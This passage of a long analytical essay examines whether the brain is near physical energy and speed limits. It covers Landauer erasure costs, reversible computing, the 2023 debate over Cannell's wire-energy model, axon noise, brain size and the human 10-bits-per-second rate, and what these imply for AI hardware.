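A marble in a tray with two dips and a ridge between them can store a bit, with each dip standing for one value. The higher the ridge, the less often random jostling knocks the marble from one dip to the other. Erasing the bit means lowering the ridge, tilting the tray so that the marble settles on the left, and raising the ridge again. If this happens slowly enough, lowering the ridge returns almost all the energy used to raise it. The unavoidable loss is kT ln 2, regardless of the ridge's height.

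DaemonicSigil had become suspicious of the 1 eV figure after working out the energy needed to erase many bits together. Reliability then takes about 50 kT for the whole batch instead of for each bit. For 100 bits, the total is 50 kT plus 100 × 0.69 kT, or about 1.2 kT per bit. Cannell objected that a device which can only erase bits in hundreds doesn't really have 100 bits, and that every bit needs its own barrier to survive. Each bit does need a barrier, but the energy stored in the barrier is lost only if the machine fails to recover it.

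DaemonicSigil's other main point is that a digital circuit could do what a synapse does. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so multiplying them and discarding the originals erases at most 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that takes 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,600 eV. If the brain uses the noise in its analog signals, a machine could add noise and gain a little energy, because taking in random bits from the surroundings is the reverse of erasing them.

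The figure of 0.32 eV leaves out the intermediate results inside a multiplier. A textbook 8-bit multiplier produces about 180 of them, and erasing them all at the Landauer limit would take only about 3 eV. The same multiplier has about 2,000 transistors. If each lost 1 eV, the total before counting the wires would be 2,000 eV, fairly close to Cannell's analog figure. So nearly all of the disagreement is about whether the hardware can recover its signal energy.

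Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose all of it, and that the brain is one of them. He admitted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. He also argued that Yudkowsky must have been comparing the brain with conventional computers too, because pumping ions would be irrelevant if the alternative were a superconducting or optical machine. That is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's reason, but it fits his number less well, because the thermodynamic limit at a given temperature applies to every kind of machine, including those Cannell excludes.

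DaemonicSigil's complaint about the wording is partly justified. Few people doubt thermodynamics, so a reader who hears that the brain is near a thermodynamic limit will assume that no invention could do much better. But Cannell's limit would change if engineers learned to recover signal energy.

### Reversible computing

An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it to a fixed voltage. Half the energy turns into heat while the wire charges, and the other half when it discharges. Raising the voltage gradually wastes less energy but makes the chip slower. If the rise takes ten times as long, the loss falls to about a tenth, and a suitable circuit can recover most of the energy stored on the wire.

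The Landauer limit still applies each time a machine that recovers its signal energy erases a bit. To get below that limit, the machine must also avoid erasing. It can do this by keeping every intermediate result until it has the answer, copying the answer, and then running the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Wolpert says that popular discussions often confuse recovering signal energy with avoiding erasure, and only the first is needed to get close to DaemonicSigil's figure.

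The physicists disagree about whether avoiding erasure would help. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that reusing the machine requires clearing its memory and its old input, which cancels the savings. Riedel told it that he is sceptical of objections about inputs and outputs, because most interesting calculations use far more memory for intermediate results than for inputs and outputs, often exponentially more. He says that with one method, a large calculation takes only two or three times as long to run reversibly. Riedel's argument seems stronger for long calculations with short answers, such as factoring a large number, than for perception, where the main task is to take in large amounts of data and discard most of it.

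Such machines are hard to build. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, Frank, a leading researcher in the field who was then at Sandia National Laboratory, said that the closest existing systems to a reversible computer were rudimentary ones such as simple oscillators. He estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. He knew of no fundamental limit on how little energy a reversible machine could lose at a given speed, though there might be one. He thought the transition to reversible computing could take decades even after researchers solved the basic problems.

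In 2023 Cannell described the field of reversible computing as, to a first approximation, Frank and some graduate students. AI companies still use conventional chips in 2026. Riedel points out that chips which lose thousands of kT per operation have little to gain from avoiding erasure, because the Landauer limit is such a small part of the energy they waste. These are good reasons for Cannell to leave reversible machines out of a forecast for the next few years, but they don't justify leaving them out of a forecast of what machines could eventually do, particularly if AI speeds up the research.

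The brain shows little sign of using these methods. Frank told Open Philanthropy that reversible circuits can use inertia to send signals at close to the speed of light while losing very little energy, whereas the brain relies on diffusion, which has no inertia. He thinks some slow chemical processes in the brain may be nearly reversible and help it compute, but he knows of no evidence that they do.

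### Computation and communication

Levy and Calvert separate the energy that neurons spend on computing from the energy they spend on sending the results to each other. They count spikes and transmitter release as communication. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of the same work, computation in the human cortex takes 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication takes 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

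Even this amount for computation is about 10^8 times the least that physics allows. The figure makes sense if one counts the information neurons produce, not the operations synapses perform. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), gives a transient rate of more than 7 bits per second for each neuron. With Lennie's 19 billion cortical neurons, this comes to about 1.3 × 10^11 bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate at the Landauer limit would take 4 × 10^-10 watts, and that version's 0.2 watts is about 5 × 10^8 times as much.

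The split between computation and communication is much less certain than the gap. In the 2020 version, communication took a little over 20 times as much energy as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had also put neurons more than 10^8 times above the limit, but assigned all but one part in 50,000 of the energy to communication. By that paper's definition of computation, one aspect of a neuron's computation is close to the physical limit. The 2021 ratio leaves one part in 36 for computation. The share changed between 2014 and 2021 because Levy's definition of computation changed.

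The split between computation and communication also matters to Cannell's argument. Closing a gap of 10^8 in computation would save little energy overall if communication used 35 times as much energy as computation and couldn't be improved. An engineer would also need a way to move information with less energy.

### Claims that the brain is at the limit

Two papers conclude that the brain works almost exactly at the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate that it uses 1.26 times the minimum power for computing and communication. They modelled groups of neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere, the arrangement they found uses the least energy, and simulated the repeating patterns of activity these groups produce. They estimated from the variety of these patterns that the human brain can do 6.24 × 10^18 floating-point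 operations a second.

In a commentary in the same journal, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, Wang (2026) accepts the result and gives the limit as 2.37 watts and actual use as about 3 watts. Dividing 2.37 watts by the number of operations per second gives 3.8 × 10^-19 joules per operation, the energy needed to erase 128 bits, or two 64-bit numbers.

The weak point of Ma and Guo's estimate is the number of operations. They assume 86 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, so their total implies about 15,000 high-precision operations per synapse every second, yet cortical neurons probably fire less than once a second on average. One of their simulated groups of ten neurons fires at 167 spikes per second, and the whole body's energy would not be enough for the cortex to average that rate. Their result would also require each ATP molecule to power about 21 erasures, although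 one molecule provides enough energy to pump only three sodium ions out of a cell. They estimated how many patterns a model could produce, which doesn't show that the brain does that much computing.

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the cortex near the Landauer limit by counting much smaller events as operations. Ion channels contain voltage sensors, and the paper treats each proton that tunnels within a sensor as one logical operation. By that count, the cortex can perform 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second, which at the Landauer limit would use about 3.6 watts, a large part of the cortex's power supply. But a neuron opens thousands of channels to send one spike, and if they all do the same job, counting their operations separately overstates the cortex's efficiency.

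### One synapse with four different minimums

The same synapse can look almost perfectly efficient or extremely wasteful, depending on what it is supposed to do. In the rodent energy budget, releasing one vesicle of transmitter and responding to it uses about 164,000 ATP molecules. At 0.5 eV per molecule, that is about 82,000 eV, not counting the spike that triggered the release.

| Job of the synapse | Hardware allowed | Least energy | Actual use is higher by a factor of |
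|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit analog multiplication | Noisy carriers, signal energy lost | 6,600 eV | 12 |
| 5-bit analog multiplication | Noisy carriers, signal energy lost | 100 eV | 800 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication | Signal energy recovered | 0.32 eV | 260,000 |
| Erasing one bit | Signal energy recovered | 0.0185 eV | 4.4 million |

With Cannell's choice of job and hardware, a real synapse uses about ten times the minimum energy, as he says. With DaemonicSigil's choice, the ratio is within a factor of two of Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. All of these figures can be reached without a mistake in physics.

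Estimates for computer chips vary in the same way. Cannell calculates that a 2021 graphics processor used about 100 watts for switching that ideal single-electron transistors could do with 1 watt, which puts it only a factor of 100 above the limit if each switch needs 1 eV. Measured against the Landauer limit of 0.0185 eV, the same chip uses about 5,000 times the minimum energy. Wolpert estimates that silicon computers are seven or eight orders of magnitude above the limit, which makes sense only if the unit of work is larger than the switching of one transistor.

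Cannell's comparison is the most useful one for an engineer building artificial synapses that work like real ones, since it suggests that a perfect copy would use perhaps a tenth of the energy. It is much less useful for estimating the least energy thinking needs, because a machine might get the same results with fewer or less precise multiplications. The Landauer limit leaves room for improvements of many orders of magnitude, but there is no design in it for achieving them, and any conventional design would also use energy in its wires.

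## Wiring, density and the size of brains

Changing the voltage at the far end of a wire requires charging its whole length, so sending a signal twice as far takes about twice the energy. A multiplication takes the same energy wherever the numbers come from, and moving them a few centimetres can take far more energy than multiplying them.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, keep most of their data in separate memory chips. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell estimates that fetching one 8-bit number from that memory takes about 10^-11 joules, about 10,000 times the minimum he gives for an 8-bit analog multiplication. A neural network the size of the brain would have to fetch about 10^15 bits at every step, and *Brain Efficiency* puts the energy for moving them 3 centimetres at almost 3,000 joules. Running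 the network at 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts for fetching alone.

The brain avoids most of this by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse itself. Only the spikes have to travel, which Cannell estimates is about 10,000 times more efficient. GPUs instead fetch each number once and use it for many inputs. If a thousand copies of the network run side by side and share every fetch, the 300 kilowatts comes to 300 watts per copy.

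Levy and Calvert estimate that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy on long-distance communication as on computation, even though it stores memory where it computes. We would therefore learn more about the brain's energy use from a physical limit on wires than from a limit on computation.

### Cannell's tiles

Cannell derives such a limit by treating a wire as a row of tiles, each a tiny computer that copies its neighbour's bit. Each tile is about a nanometre long, a length he takes from the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Copying overwrites the tile's previous bit, so each tile must use the energy of a usable bit, which is 0.1 to 1 eV depending on how reliable the bit must be.

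A millimetre of wire contains a million tiles. At 1 eV per tile, sending one bit along it takes a million eV, or 160 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which Cannell rounds to 100. At 0.1 eV per tile, it takes about 10 femtojoules, but the receiver then needs complex error correction. He reports that the wires in real chips fit this range very well and improve only slightly from one chip generation to the next.

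In the debate that followed, he defended the model by imagining the wire cut in half. A wire needs about 1 eV to deliver a bit reliably. Each half is also a wire that must deliver the bit reliably, so the two together need at least 2 eV. If the cutting continues until the pieces are a nanometre long, the total reaches 1 eV per nanometre.

For the brain, Cannell assumes that the average wire carries 10 bits a second and calculates a minimum power of about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts at lower reliability or lower data rates. His figures imply about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, which is plausible, since a cubic millimetre of cortex can hold 4 kilometres of axon. The data rate looks too high. If neurons fire less than once a second on average, each spike would have to carry more than 10 bits, over twice the 4.7 bits that researchers measured at the synapse between the optic nerve and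 the thalamus. At one bit a second the minimum is 0.1 watts, and the cortex uses 35 times that, 3.5 watts, for long-distance communication.

### Objections from the wire equations

The tile model became the main subject of a small prize contest in 2023. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel admired Cannell's analysis but said he couldn't assess it himself, so he offered $250 for a serious check. He would reward entries for deepening the debate, regardless of who turned out to be right.

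Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that a wire is not a row of separate bits. Suppose the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal at half the speed of light travels 1.5 centimetres in that time, 150 times the length of the wire, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. The Landauer limit applies to copying because the copy might have started out different from the original, and copying removes that possibility. Neighbouring parts of this wire never differ, so there is no such possibility to remove.

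Engineers calculate the energy from the wire's capacitance C, the amount of charge it takes up per volt. If the signal changes at about half of the steps, a wire that switches between 0 and V volts uses on average

E = ½CV² per bit.

Byrnes assumes a capacitance of about 0.09 picofarads per millimetre and a signal of half a volt. This gives 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is close to Cannell's lower figure. But the energy in this formula depends on the voltage, and the wire itself does not require half a volt.

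Transistors need about half a volt because they block current with an energy barrier, and at much lower voltages too many electrons get over the barrier when the transistor is supposed to be off. The wire alone needs only about 0.7 millivolts for a signal to be well above thermal noise. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so a half-volt signal uses about 500,000 times more energy than the wire needs.

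That factor is too high for short wires. Byrnes says in a footnote that each bit may need up to about 20 kT, or half an eV, whatever the distance. Even with that minimum, a wire a hundredth of a millimetre long could use about 1,300 times less energy than it does now.

Nobody yet knows how to mass-produce chips that would save this energy. Byrnes, who credits the analysis to the Berkeley engineer Eli Yablonovitch, describes several devices that might save it, including a tiny converter that raises the voltage just before each transistor and a mechanical switch that a very small voltage can close. He thinks at least some are physically sound, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial versions.

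Another contestant, who goes by spxtr, tested the bound on a cable that anyone can buy. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reprints the calculation, which is for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. One watt of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz, less than a tenth of it comes out, and the remaining 0.9 watts or so heats the cable. The thermal noise in a cable at 100°C is only about 2.6 × 10^-11 watts over that bandwidth, so the signal that arrives is still more than three billion times stronger than the noise. Shannon's formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry is

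capacity = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal power and N the noise power. Here it gives 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length of the cable gives about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below Cannell's lower figure.

Cannell replied that working coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Those figures are too low to support a minimum of 10. Spxtr pointed out that the measurements also include the powered electronics at each end, and that real links don't use the full capacity of their cables.

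Cannell's better reply narrowed the claim to wires packed as densely as possible, where a few electrons represent each bit, and he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental". A thick cable can carry a bit as an electromagnetic wave with much less loss, but it would not fit between the transistors of a chip or the neurons of a brain. He also suggested that carbon nanotube wires might use about 1,000 times less energy, although they would be slower. The limit then becomes a trade-off between energy, space and speed.

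Even for dense wiring, the tiles don't describe how a signal moves. A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the model to papers by the engineers Cavin and Zhirnov on the smallest possible chips. In their model, each switch has to pass its output to about four others, and the wiring tiles' energy is the energy needed to make those copies. For long wires, Cavin and Zhirnov use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

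Cannell's remaining argument is that evolution and engineers, working with different materials, arrived at about the same energy per bit per nanometre. He takes this as evidence of a hard limit. The rodent energy budget confirms this agreement. For each spike, charging 4 centimetres of axon, along with the cell body and dendrites, takes about 96 million ATP molecules at 0.5 eV each, or 1.2 eV per nanometre of axon.

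However, this energy goes into charging the axon's membrane, and it grows with the axon's circumference. An axon twice as thick would use about twice as much energy per nanometre, although the row of tiles would be the same length. The figure for axons matches Cannell's 1 eV because these axons are 0.3 micrometres thick. The figure for chips matches because transistors need half a volt, which is a separate cause. Byrnes calls the match for chips a remarkable coincidence.

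Four people won the contest and received $150 each: Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested applying the bound to a cable. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but the debate left him "much more skeptical". He now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called his choice of winners a layman's assessment, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the physics. The wire equations are much stronger evidence against the tile model. Cannell's range describes the wires that engineers know how to put on a chip today, and may do so for years, but it isn't a physical minimum.

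### How thin an axon can be

Thinner axons would save energy as well as space, as Castelvecchi notes in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, but stray openings of their ion channels would set off too many false spikes.

The size of the noise depends on the number of channels. If N channels are each open with probability p, the random variation in their total current, as a fraction of the average, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)).

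White, Rubinstein and Kay conclude from this in *Channel noise in neurons* that the noise falls with the square root of the number of channels. If each channel is open a tenth of the time, the current varies by 3 percent with 10,000 channels and by 30 percent with 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but Laughlin told Scientific American that they would also take more energy to switch.

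Very fine axons are difficult to record from, so *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002) used a computer model that simulates random channel openings. Faisal, White and Laughlin published the fuller study in 2005. In their simulations of both mammalian and squid axons, false spikes became significant, at more than one every 50 seconds, once the diameter fell to between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres, according to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. *Axon size matters*, a journal news item, reports that the rate rises exponentially below that width. Squid and mammals are only distantly related, so the similar results suggest that small changes to the channels would not lower the limit by much.

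Scientific American's figure of six false spikes a second for the smallest real axons is harder to accept. It is nearly 40 times Lennie's average firing rate for the human cortex, so such an axon would carry mostly noise unless its neuron was unusually active. Either very few axons are that thin or the simulated rate is too high.

*Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, a preprint by Betancourt and Machta (2026), examines whether a better channel could avoid the noise. A channel senses voltage through the ions around it, which move at random. A sensor a few nanometres across makes errors mainly because it responds to a small number of separate charges. It can reduce the error by averaging for longer. To detect a change of 10 millivolts, it needs between 0.1 and 10 microseconds, depending on its width. Real channels have to respond in about 10 microseconds where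 spikes travel fastest, so the preprint concludes that they work within a factor of ten of the limit set by thermal noise.

That conclusion holds for the narrowest sensors the preprint considers, which are about 1 nanometre wide. For a 5-nanometre sensor, the limit is about 0.3 microseconds, and the real channel is about 30 times slower. Single-channel experiments show a response in about 100 microseconds, even further from the limit. Betancourt and Machta also cannot rule out that a different kind of measurement would be less sensitive to the noise. Still, the noise comes from salt water at body temperature, so redesigning the protein would not remove it.

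### Why larger brains need more wiring

If axons can't get much thinner, a brain can add neurons only by growing, and the wiring then grows faster than the number of neurons. In a brain where every neuron connects to a fixed share of the others, 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections. Real brains have fewer connections than this. Douglas Fox reports in Scientific American (2011) that larger brains are divided into more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each area and few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told him that this division, which biologists long took for a sign of intelligence, is partly a way of coping with size. Size may also explain why the two halves of the brain specialise, since specialising reduces the number of long axons between them.

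Distance also causes delays. Signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40 percent. If a brain doubled in width and kept its delays the same, its signals would have to travel twice as fast, which at that rate would take axons four times as thick. Each long axon would then have 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, so it would take up 32 times the volume and use eight times the energy.

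As Fox says in the podcast *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), a million thicker axons push parts of the brain further apart, so signals have even further to travel. The evolved compromise is that axons get thicker in larger brains, but not thick enough to prevent longer delays. Even so, white matter, which consists of bundled axons, takes up a greater share of larger brains.

These long connections seem to be worth the space they take up. AI Impacts' *Brain wiring* estimates that long-range fibres make up only about 20 percent of the brain's total wire length. Fox describes a 2009 brain-imaging study by Martijn van den Heuvel, in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another study found better working memory in people with more direct connections, but it had only 29 participants. Both results fit the idea that cutting wire length too far can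 reduce a brain's performance, but neither shows that better wiring causes higher intelligence.

How quickly the problem grows depends on the size of the neurons. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which lie further apart. But Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that primate neurons hardly get larger as brain size increases. When brain mass doubles between primate species, the number of neurons roughly doubles too, while in rodents it rises by only 60 percent. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain.

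A limit for one kind of brain can be a poor guide to another. Someone who knew only rodents might have overestimated the weight of a brain with 100 billion neurons by a factor of 30, and concluded that such a brain was impossible. The primate design probably isn't the most compact either, since crows and parrots pack their neurons more tightly than primates do. A crow can solve problems that a cow can't, even though the cow's brain is many times larger. Any estimate of the largest useful brain based on the wiring of mammals depends on an assumed cell size, and birds show that smaller cells can support clever behaviour. This doesn't prove that evolution could build a human-sized brain with neurons as dense as a crow's.

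Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, where each addition to the brain helps less than the one before. The evidence on wiring supports this claim, which is weaker than saying that the human brain has already reached its largest useful size.

### Heat, birth and food

A more compact brain would have shorter wires. Cannell estimates from the volume of the brain's synapses and wiring that it is at most 100 times wider than it strictly needs to be, and more likely ten times. A brain a tenth as wide would use about a tenth of the energy on wiring. This is a large exception to the claim that the brain is near its limits, and Cannell attributes it mainly to the need for cooling.

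Cannell calculates that a surface of 0.01 square metres has to be about 90°C to radiate 10 watts, and that a brain a tenth as wide would have to be around 900°C to radiate the same power. The area he uses is too small, since even a smooth ball with the brain's volume of roughly 1,000 cubic centimetres has a surface of nearly 0.05 square metres. Radiation is also the wrong way to cool a brain. Cannell recognises that humans cool theirs actively, by sweating over the whole skin, but in that case the brain's surface area doesn't determine its temperature.

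Blood carries away most of the brain's heat. Roughly 0.7 litres flow through the brain every minute, and 20 watts warms that much blood by about half a degree. Cooling therefore allows a somewhat smaller or somewhat hotter brain, but not one a tenth as wide, which would have a thousandth of the volume. The same blood would have to pass through a cubic centimetre of tissue, at a rate of twelve times the tissue's volume every second. Cannell is right that a living brain couldn't shrink that far at the same power, but the reason is blood flow rather than radiation.

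The other limits on brain size come from the body. Anthropologists have suggested that a larger head might not fit through the birth canal of a species that walks upright. Fox sets this aside, assuming that evolution could find a way around it.

The need for more food is harder to avoid. Even at its present size, the brain takes 65 percent of a newborn's resting energy. Doubling the size of an adult's brain at the same power per gram would raise the body's resting power use from 100 watts to 120, and the brain's share from a fifth to a third. A well-fed person today could easily eat that much more, but for most of human evolution the extra food might have been hard to find, and a larger brain would have been dangerous to inherit if its benefits outweighed its energy needs only in good years.

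### Which of these limits apply to machines

Some of the limits would disappear even for a machine made of living neurons. Byrnes imagines warehouses of brains in vats, each far larger than a person could carry, fed by robots and cooled by fluid at 1°C instead of warm blood. Birth canals and food shortages would no longer constrain them, but ion channel noise and axon delays would remain. Cannell objected that such brains would take too long to train.

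An electronic machine also avoids the noise limit on axons, and its signals travel much faster. The fastest axons carry a signal 10 centimetres in about a millisecond. A signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 150 kilometres in that time, so a machine that worked at the brain's pace could be as large as a city with no more delay than a brain has. A faster machine would have to be smaller or have longer delays relative to its pace.

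Heat and the movement of data remain problems for chips. GPUs produce so much heat that engineers build them as thin, flat sheets with large heat sinks and fans, which makes memory harder to reach. If the parts of a flat chip shrink to a tenth of their width, 100 times as many transistors fit on it, but Cannell estimates that the density of wires leaving the chip rises at best tenfold. Each transistor then has a smaller share of the connection to outside memory. Engineers can spread the work over more chips, which requires more wiring between them, or move memory closer to the circuits that use it, as in the brain.

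## Slow neurons and the speed of thought

Electronic parts are about a million times faster than neurons in both operating rate and signal speed, as Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency*. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while an ordinary chip runs through about a billion clock cycles in that time. The fastest axons carry spikes at up to 100 metres a second, while signals cross a chip at roughly half the speed of light.

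This difference in speed would let an AI think a million times faster than a person, and get through a year of thought in about half a minute, if a chip did as much thinking in one cycle as a brain does in a millisecond. But in a millisecond, any of the brain's 86 billion neurons can respond to its inputs, and they all work in parallel. In one cycle, each of a chip's thousands of arithmetic units typically does one multiplication or addition.

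### Power, clock rate and memory

Cannell explains the brain's slowness mainly by its small energy budget, because the low voltage of neurons accounts for only part of it. A chip's top clock rate is roughly proportional to

(V − Vₜ)²/V,

where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ is the voltage at which its transistors switch on. Typical chip values of 1 volt and 0.5 volts give 0.25. The equivalent values for neurons, 0.070 and 0.055 volts, give 0.0032, which is about 78 times lower. At the brain's voltages, a gigahertz chip would still run at about 13 megahertz, thousands of times faster than any neuron fires.

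In Cannell's view, the rest of the explanation is power, which is the energy per operation times the number of operations per second. If the brain already uses close to the least possible energy per operation, a faster copy needs proportionally more power. The brain-like device he describes would use 10 watts at a kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. The average neuron fires far less often than a thousand times a second, but a thousandfold speed-up needs a thousand times the power from any starting rate.

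A device the size of a brain that gave off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. A larger device would be easier to cool, but its signals would have further to travel. A machine running at the brain's pace could be 150 kilometres across without longer delays than a brain has, so one 1,000 times faster could be 150 metres across, and it would need only 10 kilowatts. One 100,000 times faster would have to fit a megawatt of hardware into 1.5 metres, which would be very hard to cool. By Cannell's figures, a millionfold speed-up of a whole brain looks hopeless on conventional hardware, but a thousandfold one is well within these limits if engineers can match the brain's energy use per operation.

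The power budget also forces a choice between speed and memory. A device that ran a million times faster than the brain on the same power could have only about 200 million synapses, compared with the brain's 200 trillion, if the same fraction were active at each step. Cannell argues that a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one, partly because a learner has to store what it has observed. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, after compression, and that the brain's synapses can store about the same amount, which he thinks is probably not a coincidence.

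The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) give a much lower figure for what people take in. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they calculate that someone who memorised things at 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, some 30,000 times less than Cannell's estimate. They accept that unconscious learning could add more, but know of no convincing account of how. If they are right, the brain's memory is far larger than a record of experience requires, and Cannell needs another explanation for its size. Perhaps the brain needs most of its synapses for computing.

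The same choice arises with AI chips. Graphics processors are better suited to running many minds at roughly human speed than to running a single very fast one. Cannell estimates that a 2021 graphics processor does enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 processors could hold the network, and together they could run 1,000 copies at that speed. They couldn't easily run one copy 1,000 times faster, because every step involves reading the whole network from memory. Nvidia's RTX 3090, the card Cannell uses as his example, has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 936 gigabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory only about 39 times a second, even though its clock ticks more than a billion times.

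### The hundred-step argument

People can recognise an object in a fraction of a second, even though their neurons are slow. Researchers on neural networks have argued since the 1980s that the brain must therefore use very few sequential steps. In Cannell's version of the argument, people perform complex visual recognition, and some other cognitive tasks, in 100 milliseconds to a second. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, because a group of neurons has to collect a few spikes and pass on the result, so there is time for only about ten to a hundred stages. An ordinary computer program may run through millions of instructions for the same task, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel.

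Cannell infers that the brain's circuits use close to the minimum possible number of sequential steps. He concludes that a superintelligence on any conventional computer could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

This argument is fairly good for quick recognition. If the brain takes ten steps, a better design could be at most ten times faster, and probably much less. If it takes a hundred, there is more room for improvement. But the argument compares two machines on equal hardware, so it doesn't limit how much faster than a person an AI could be. Cannell's conclusion would still hold if an artificial brain ran a thousand times faster than a biological one.

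Cannell's step from vision to all cognition is weaker. He argues that the cortex is a general learning system, since the areas that normally handle vision will learn to process sound if they receive input from the ears instead. Evidence that vision is efficient would then be evidence that everything the cortex does is efficient. But seeing and hearing are both forms of quick perception. An hour of thought leaves time for 360,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, and the speed of vision doesn't show that all of them are necessary. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in order takes 99 additions, but someone who notices that they form 50 pairs, each with a total of 101, needs only one multiplication. Cannell leaves learned methods like this out of his analysis.

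Deliberate thought also seems to use much less parallel processing than vision. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A machine that examined 20 lines of play at once could finish in a twentieth of the time, even if each step took just as long.

They see no obvious shortage of neurons that would explain why people can't do this. A realistic model of a simple decision circuit needs only 2,000 neurons. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, used 650,000, about as many as in a few square millimetres of cortex. They estimate that the prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

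These comparisons make it doubtful that slow, deliberate thinking takes close to the minimum number of steps. They don't prove that the brain could run many trains of thought at once, because judging a chess position may take far more neurons than sorting a photograph. Meister told Scientific American that why people can't have many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery".

### Ten bits a second

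Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any one of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

They calculate the information rate of typing from an advanced typist's speed of 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because this makes no difference to the text.

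Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it, to check whether slow fingers are the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second. Competitors usually divide their time about equally between looking and turning, which would be surprising if movement were much slower than perception.

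Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing between responses in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
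| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

Measurements of this kind go back to the early years of information theory. In 1952, the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that this implies a constant information rate, since the number of bits rises in the same way. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a similar result for pointing with a computer mouse, at 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second.

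The senses take in far more. A single cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so an eye's 6 million cones have a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9 and divide it by 10 bits a second to get a ratio of 100 million, which they say may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

### What the figure leaves out

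Part of that ratio comes from counting two different things. The figure for the eye includes every signal that a cone can distinguish from noise, useful or not, while the figure for behaviour includes only differences that matter to the task. If the calculation for typing also counted the force and timing of every keystroke, the output would be higher and the ratio smaller.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, makes a similar point about solving a Rubik's cube. The solver makes only a few high-level choices a second, such as which face to turn next. For each turn, the solver must also grip the cube, coordinate many muscles and correct errors by touch, none of which counts towards the 10 bits. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a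 trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

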